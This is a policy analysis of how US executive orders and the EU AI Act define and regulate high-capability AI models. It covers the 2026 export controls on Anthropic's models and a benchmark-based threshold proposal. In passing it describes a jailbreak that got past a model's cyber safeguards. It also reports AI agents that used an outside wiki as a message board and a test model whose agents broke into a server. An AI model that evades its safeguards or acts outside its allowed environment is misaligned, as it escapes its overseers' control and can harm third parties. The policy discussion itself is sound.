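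Testers can check the cyber example more directly, because they can see whether an exploit works. The Anthropic model that found many software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, would very probably have met this criterion if the order had still been in force. Testers would still have to judge how many targets make a wide range. The third example is the hardest to check. A test can show that a model is able to hide its actions from a monitor, but researchers have to create an artificial situation for it, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

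The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to abilities that a model does not yet show. This matters most for open-weight models, which people outside the developer can retrain. But the order sets no limit on how much time or money an "easy" modification can take. A week of fine-tuning costing $50,000 is easy for a government but probably out of reach for a lone criminal.

A final clause keeps a model in the category whatever safeguards its developer adds. A heavily filtered public chatbot and an unfiltered research version of the same model therefore have the same legal status. In 2026 the government would treat two such versions quite differently.

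### Compute figures as a stopgap

Reporting duties under the order began before there was an official way to test for the fifth element. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, had 270 days to write testing guidelines. Companies also had to report training they were only planning, when there was no model to test. This timetable probably explains the interim rule. Until Commerce defined technical conditions for reporting, which it was then to update regularly, it had to rely on compute, a rough proxy that developers can estimate in advance.

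The general threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) counted, a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching number formats. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order includes no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that a biology model can be far smaller than a chatbot and still be dangerous in its own field.

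The compute threshold and the definition did not cover the same models. A protein model with three billion parameters would be too small, and probably too narrow, to meet the definition, but its developer would still have had to report it if training took more than 10^23 operations. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might meet all five elements of the definition, yet the interim rule would not have required its developer to report it.

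A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how it protected both from intruders. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what it had done in response. Until NIST issued its guidance, the results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. But the interim wording covered only tests the company had run, so a developer that had never tested for biological risk had no biological results to report.

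Owners of computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, housed in one data centre with fast internal connections. Running at 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

The same order also had a rule about users. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. The interim test for that potential was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the size threshold. The companies would not have had to report American customers who did the same.

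President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, by Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had lasted almost fifteen months. The revocation removed the definition, the instruction to collect reports on models and clusters, and the duty to update the technical conditions. No statute had established the category, so it ended with the order. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Biden administration had issued that rule in its last days, and it included a related control on the export of model weights.

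### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that created a new category, the covered frontier model. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, does not publicly define the term. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for covered models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, determines which models qualify after consulting other officials.

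The text has no counterpart to the four general elements of the 2023 definition, so a small or specialised model can qualify if it is good enough at hacking. Hacking is also the only danger still listed. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would presumably fall outside the category. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing move away from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, and towards security against attackers.

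Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because this period comes before release to partners rather than to the public, a developer that follows the whole sequence may take longer than a month to reach ordinary customers. The government and the developer choose the partners together. Another part of the order directs officials to help get covered models, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Designation therefore lets officials examine a possible weapon early and gives defenders a head start in using it.

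Under the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This narrow wording leaves in place any powers agencies have under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service identifies several ways in which the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the secret criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a risk. Holding files on model design and cyber threats would also make agencies a target for intruders. The order provided no new funding.

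### What is known of the framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public therefore knows the framework only through the order's text and press reports.

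Some of this secrecy has a purpose. Published tests could leak into training data, and they would show foreign intelligence services what the NSA can recognise. These are good reasons to classify the benchmarks and perhaps the threshold, but not to withhold an unclassified document about procedure.

A coalition from both left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers mostly had no part in the preview. A small developer that plans to publish its weights has the most reason to want to know early whether its model is covered, because it cannot withdraw the model if the NSA later decides that it was.

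A second criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The order's wording is slightly less clear. The sentence that names the director comes directly after the words about setting the threshold, and the passage on judging individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". Still, no other official has that job, so the Federation's reading is the natural one.

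The Federation's remedy would keep the tests secret. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, would act as third-party assessors. They already have secure premises and cleared staff, and they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. There are currently no criteria for trusted partners, so NIST would separately publish some. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but adding one seems worthwhile, at least for borderline cases. It would help guard against mistakes and favouritism, though a developer or foreign government without clearance would still have to take the result on trust.

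### The Anthropic case

#### From release to shutdown

On June 9, 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed many questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected defenders of important software. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

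Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, pieces together the press accounts. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and had used it to get information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

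The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, so the company evidently knew of the complaint before the deadline.

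The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived on June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

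#### The two legal grounds

The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters need no public rulemaking, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two grounds.

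One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The other was a military intelligence rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

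#### Partial exemption and withdrawal

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent another letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place.

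Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The difference was that the government could name every organisation that would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open a Fable 5 account. The strength of the model and its filters cannot explain the order, because both versions had the same underlying model and Fable 5 had the better filters.

On the same day, after a request from the administration, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the limited release as a result of pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what his company thought best.

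Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm is not a neutral observer, since it represented a company that sued over the controls, but its point is about the letter's contents.

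#### The government's reasons and the company's account

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Sacks argued instead that the jailbreak itself gave access to a working cyber weapon.

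Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was needed.

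Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has gaps of that size, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop practically all new releases. The company did not object to government power over unsafe models, but wanted that power to rest on a statute with a clear, fair and technically grounded process.

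Later tests supported the claim that the demonstration itself was harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

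These results do not fully address government officials' concern about what else an attacker might get from a model as capable as Mythos once one filter had failed. A weaker model's success at the easy task does not show whether it could do the difficult ones. Anthropic's better argument is that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful abilities. The testers' long search is evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but the company itself expected someone to find one eventually.

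Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which Kessler named as the government's assessor, thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the letter, though it may have reached that view only after the letter.

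### A worry about capability in a law about users

The dispute was entirely about how well the model could attack software and how easily someone could get past its filters to use that ability. The 2023 definition would have addressed the first issue, and it would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike. But in June 2026 the only mandatory tool officials had ready was an export law, and export controls depend on who receives an item and where.

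Because of this mismatch, the licence requirement covered a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's own safety staff but not a criminal in Ohio with the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) warned that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The law was not meant to restrict American defenders, but they lost the models because the company could not sort its users in time. Anthropic eventually fixed a filter and did not change who could open an account.

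An administration official told Axios, as Nolan reports, that other models on the market had not passed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This remark set a capability threshold by reference to a product, without a published test, about ten days after an order that disclaimed preclearance. Kessler explicitly connected the two regimes in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

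In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all of them against one standard, and what would get the controls lifted. A rule that designated models by capability would have had to settle these points before anyone could apply it, while a letter to one company did not. Leaving them unsettled also fed the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any link to that dispute.

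### The legal objections

The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

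A deeper objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights are probably technology in this sense, but a customer who sends a question to Anthropic's servers receives only an answer, not the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those three opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

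The government could argue that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because foreign laboratories can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that ordinary software carries a similar risk. Engineers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules expressly do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that particular answers count as technology because they contain information needed to build controlled cyber weapons. That theory fits the danger better, but it would justify controls on those answers, whereas the letter restricted the models as a whole.

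The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's testimony only partly addresses this, since he discussed what "is informed" letters require but not that process.

No court has settled these points in the Anthropic case. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive and dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The objection about remote access looks strong, given the bureau's own opinions. Commerce could avoid some of the other objections by writing a general rule. Mayer Brown points out that export regulations already have a holding category for new items, where the bureau could publish the technical features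 that concern it. Developers would then have a published capability threshold, but the remote-access problem would remain.

### The two orders compared

Neither order's provisions on these categories gave officials the power to stop a release, so the June controls had to come from another law.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025 | Since June 2, 2026 |
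| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangerous capabilities | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control, as examples | Advanced cyber capabilities only |
| Other elements | Broad data, self-supervision, tens of billions of parameters, wide applicability | None in the public text |
| Threshold | Public wording without capability scores; interim reporting lines of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Classified |
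| Safeguards | Do not take a model out of the category | No public provision |
| Deciding body | Commerce set the conditions for reporting; no named official designated individual models | Director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials |
| What companies do | Mandatory reports on training, weights, security and red-team results | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
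| Updating | Commerce to revise the technical conditions regularly | Agencies to maintain the benchmarks, with no timetable |

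## The European category: general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU wrote its category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", into a statute, the AI Act of 2024. A change of leadership in Brussels therefore cannot end it overnight, the way President Trump's order ended the first American category. The EU category depends on definitions in Article 3. The main requirement for a general-purpose model is "significant generality". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products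 that depend on the model.

These definitions contain no numbers. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission (the EU's executive) says that, as a rough guide, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act itself sets the figure for systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher.

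### From training run to classification

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, a model belongs to the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

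Suppose a company plans to train a model for 150 days on a cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second. The run will take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the line on day 116. Under *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. This company knows from its own plan, so it cannot wait for day 116. If it had planned only 100 days and decided on day 90 to extend the run, the two weeks would start with that decision. (Real totals are harder to work out, because they also include later training and some of the computing used to make synthetic data.)

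When it notifies the European Commission, the company may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The company has to prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough support. The Commission accepts the argument that a model is less capable than the most advanced models, so a company whose expensive training run went badly could have its model excluded from the category. Safeguards generally don't help, because the model still presents a risk even if a filter may make that risk acceptable. The revoked American definition of dual-use foundation models treated safeguards the same way.

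The extra duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition, even if the company contests the classification, and they stop only if the Commission accepts the company's arguments. A company that notifies the Commission before training has no model to test, so it has no evidence that the model is weak. The Commission therefore accepts information later, and it may set conditions for reconsidering the case.

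Under the statute, compute is only one way to show that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the most advanced models on every test would meet the definition, and under a literal reading its provider would have to notify the Commission. But the Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model. In practice, the compute threshold is the only automatic trigger, and the Commission has to find strong models below it.

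The Commission can change the figure without a new statute. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

### Designation below the compute figure

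The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises its AI Office. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, allows the panel to send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions of Article 51, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model. The panel has 60 members, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and their appointments began on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The duties on providers had begun ten months earlier, so for most of the category's first year the panel had no members to send an alert.

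Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for these decisions. The first three are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, which can be estimated from the cost, time or energy used in training. The fourth covers the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences. The fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it has. The last two concern reach. The law presumes a high impact on the market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users.

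The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. The Commission could designate a model trained with relatively little compute because it does well on benchmarks, or possibly a mediocre model because many European businesses use it. The second case is legally less certain. Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which seems to allow it, but Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks by definition.

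A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Designations do not expire. A provider whose model crossed the compute figure, and whose argument against classification was rejected, has no equivalent right to ask again after six months, although the Commission has said that it may take new information into account.

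As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating any model below 10^25 FLOP. The official list of models in the category does not appear to be public either. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets, but sets no deadline. Outsiders can guess whether the largest models are in the category from estimates of their training compute. For a model near the threshold, a business customer or a foreign government cannot tell whether the model is below it, has won an exemption, or belongs to a provider that never notified the Commission. The public also lacks a list of models above the American threshold, which is itself classified.

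### Duties and enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists both sets. None of the providers concerned needs permission to release a model, and most have signed the voluntary code of practice, which describes how to meet these obligations.

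These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission treats a model and any later versions that the same provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the longer deadline can cover a version released this year under a new name. Whether it does may depend on training details that the provider has not published.

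The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand information, get access to a model and test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers can also be fined for giving false or misleading answers or refusing access. Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks with companies, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers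 related to AI Act obligations*.

The Commission began using the powers within weeks. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, most of them not already in informal contact with it. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived, which matters because Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks. On September 11 the same spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

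*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said on December 4 that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Critics within the EU have still complained about the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

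These cases have exposed doubt about how far the category reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Article 3 excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model was not yet a general-purpose model under the Act when its agents broke into someone's server. One reply is that the duty to notify can begin before training does, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover a model until its release. Another is that the Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there, though a pure test model might not meet either condition. This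 is a serious weakness in a rule about capability, because releasing a model does not change what it can do.

In an open letter in November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself. A provider that underestimates its compute, by mistake or on purpose, does not notify the Commission, which then has to find the model by some other means.

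### A relative standard for absolute harms

"High-impact capabilities" is a relative standard, because whether a model has them depends on what other models can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk mainly to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". But the harms it gives as examples don't depend on how a model compares with others. They include easier development of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. A model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen will still be able to do so after a better model comes out.

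The two standards can give different results, because the relative one can include models that are not dangerous and exclude models that are. Suppose a model becomes useful to a weapon-maker when it scores 50 on some scale of ability. In the first year the best model scores 40, and the relative standard designates it although it cannot do the harm. In the third year the best models score 60, and both standards designate the same models. By the fifth year the best models score 90 and the Commission has raised the threshold to 80. A model that scores 60 then leaves the category, although it is still ten points above the level at which it became dangerous.

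The Act allows this to happen in at least two ways. If the Commission raised the compute figure to 10^26 FLOP, every model between the old and new figures would lose the presumption at once. Even if the figure stayed the same, a provider could argue that newer models had overtaken its own. The Commission could try to keep an older model in the category by designating it individually, but Article 51 again requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The word "impact" leaves some room for interpretation, and the Commission would probably have to rely on it to keep a dangerous older model in the category. Once a model left the category, its provider would no longer have to test it for systemic risks, guard its weights or report serious incidents under these rules.

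There is still a decent case for the relative standard. The newest models deserve the closest scrutiny because they have abilities that nobody has yet seen in use, whereas older models have a record. Defenders also improve, so a model that finds software flaws does less damage once maintainers have used its successor to repair their software. A moving threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies roughly constant, which the safety chapter's drafters had expected to be 5 to 15. Finally, legislators did not have to agree in 2024 on how much biological knowledge is too much, which they probably could not have done.

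These are mostly reasons to bring new models into the category, and they are weaker as reasons to let old ones out. The argument about defenders also works much better for software than for disease, because no patch makes people immune to a new pathogen. A relative standard for entry and an absolute one for exit would be more coherent, so that a provider could remove its model from the category only by showing that it lacked the dangerous abilities. The wording of Article 52 would allow something close to this, since the test is whether the model presents systemic risks. The Commission's guidance leans towards a relative standard for exit, since it accepts proof that a model is behind the frontier.

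Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law rather than resolving it, with systemic risk as a flexible yet uncertain category. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports this. A strict reading covers only models level with the leading one, while a looser reading might include a model a year behind. The Act does not specify how close to the leading model a model must be, or which tests to use for the comparison.

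### Turning benchmark scores into a threshold

The most concrete attempt to fill that gap is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares that with the score of a reference model. The Commission has not endorsed the proposal.

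Their worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions from many subjects. GPQA-diamond has hard science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics set, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. Each result is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1.

The method is principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many measurements to a few. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. For benchmark i, the analyst subtracts the average result mᵢ of the 33 models and divides by the spread sᵢ, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate. The analysis then finds the direction in which the points differ most. That direction consists of one number pᵢ for each benchmark, and a model's score is its position along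 it:

Score = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Because the averages and spreads are fixed, the formula simplifies to a weighted sum and a constant:

Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

Here x₁ is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, x₂ its result on GPQA-diamond, x₃ on MATH-level-5 and x₄ on HumanEval.

The average model in the table scores zero. The score accounts for 69% of the variation among the models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The four tests contribute almost equally once the analyst adjusts for their different spreads. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because results on it varied least. A plain average would give nearly the same ranking, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest it as a simpler alternative that a regulator could explain to the public more easily.

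For illustration, they set the threshold at 0.99, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows some of their results, along with four imaginary models that do equally well on every test.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
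| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Imaginary | 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0.99 |
| Imaginary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.89 |
| Imaginary | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4.39 |
| Imaginary (ceiling) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.90 |

The results and the compute figure classify some models differently. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but it scores below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above the threshold, although its published size and training data imply only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a score like this one replaced the compute figure, Llama 3.1 405B would leave the category and DeepSeek-V3 would enter it.

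The choice of reference model matters more than the mathematics. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but only two reach that of o1-preview, an OpenAI model released a few months later. Changing the reference from GPT-4o to o1-preview would remove seven models from the category, including GPT-4o, even though their weights would be unchanged. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the regulator, who would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. They thought o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July 2025.

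Models would be tested in steps so that weak ones need not take every test. A model would first need at least 65% on MMLU-Pro, then 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass these steps would take the remaining tests and get an overall score. The full set would add two benchmarks on which models work as agents, one for repairing software and one for machine-learning tasks. The cut-offs are illustrative and do not quite fit the formula, since the imaginary model with 61.5% on everything ties with GPT-4o on the overall score but would drop out at the first step.

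### What happens near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Under the formula, a model that gets 90% on all four tests scores 3.89, one that gets 95% scores 4.39, and one with full marks scores 4.90. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes but adds only half a point, while the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, the best model in the table, was more than four times as large. These tests would not reveal whether two models at 90% and 95% differ in what they can do for an attacker over several days of work, and that difference could be great.

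Some of the tests were close to this point when the proposal came out. o3-mini had already reached 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer distinguished the leading models. They would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. That seems too late, because if the top three scored 98.5% on all four tests, each would have a score of 4.75, only 0.15 below the maximum, and the rule would still keep every test. Wrong answers in the official key can also put the real ceiling below 100%, so the proposal would let the regulator lower the ceiling.

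They recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds, list of models and testing instructions every six months. New benchmarks would keep the score informative, but they would also change the weights and the zero point, so scores from different versions would not be comparable unless the regulator tested some of the same models under both. Companies would also find it harder to plan, because the tests and threshold could change during a long training run, whereas a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not.

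### How robust is the score?

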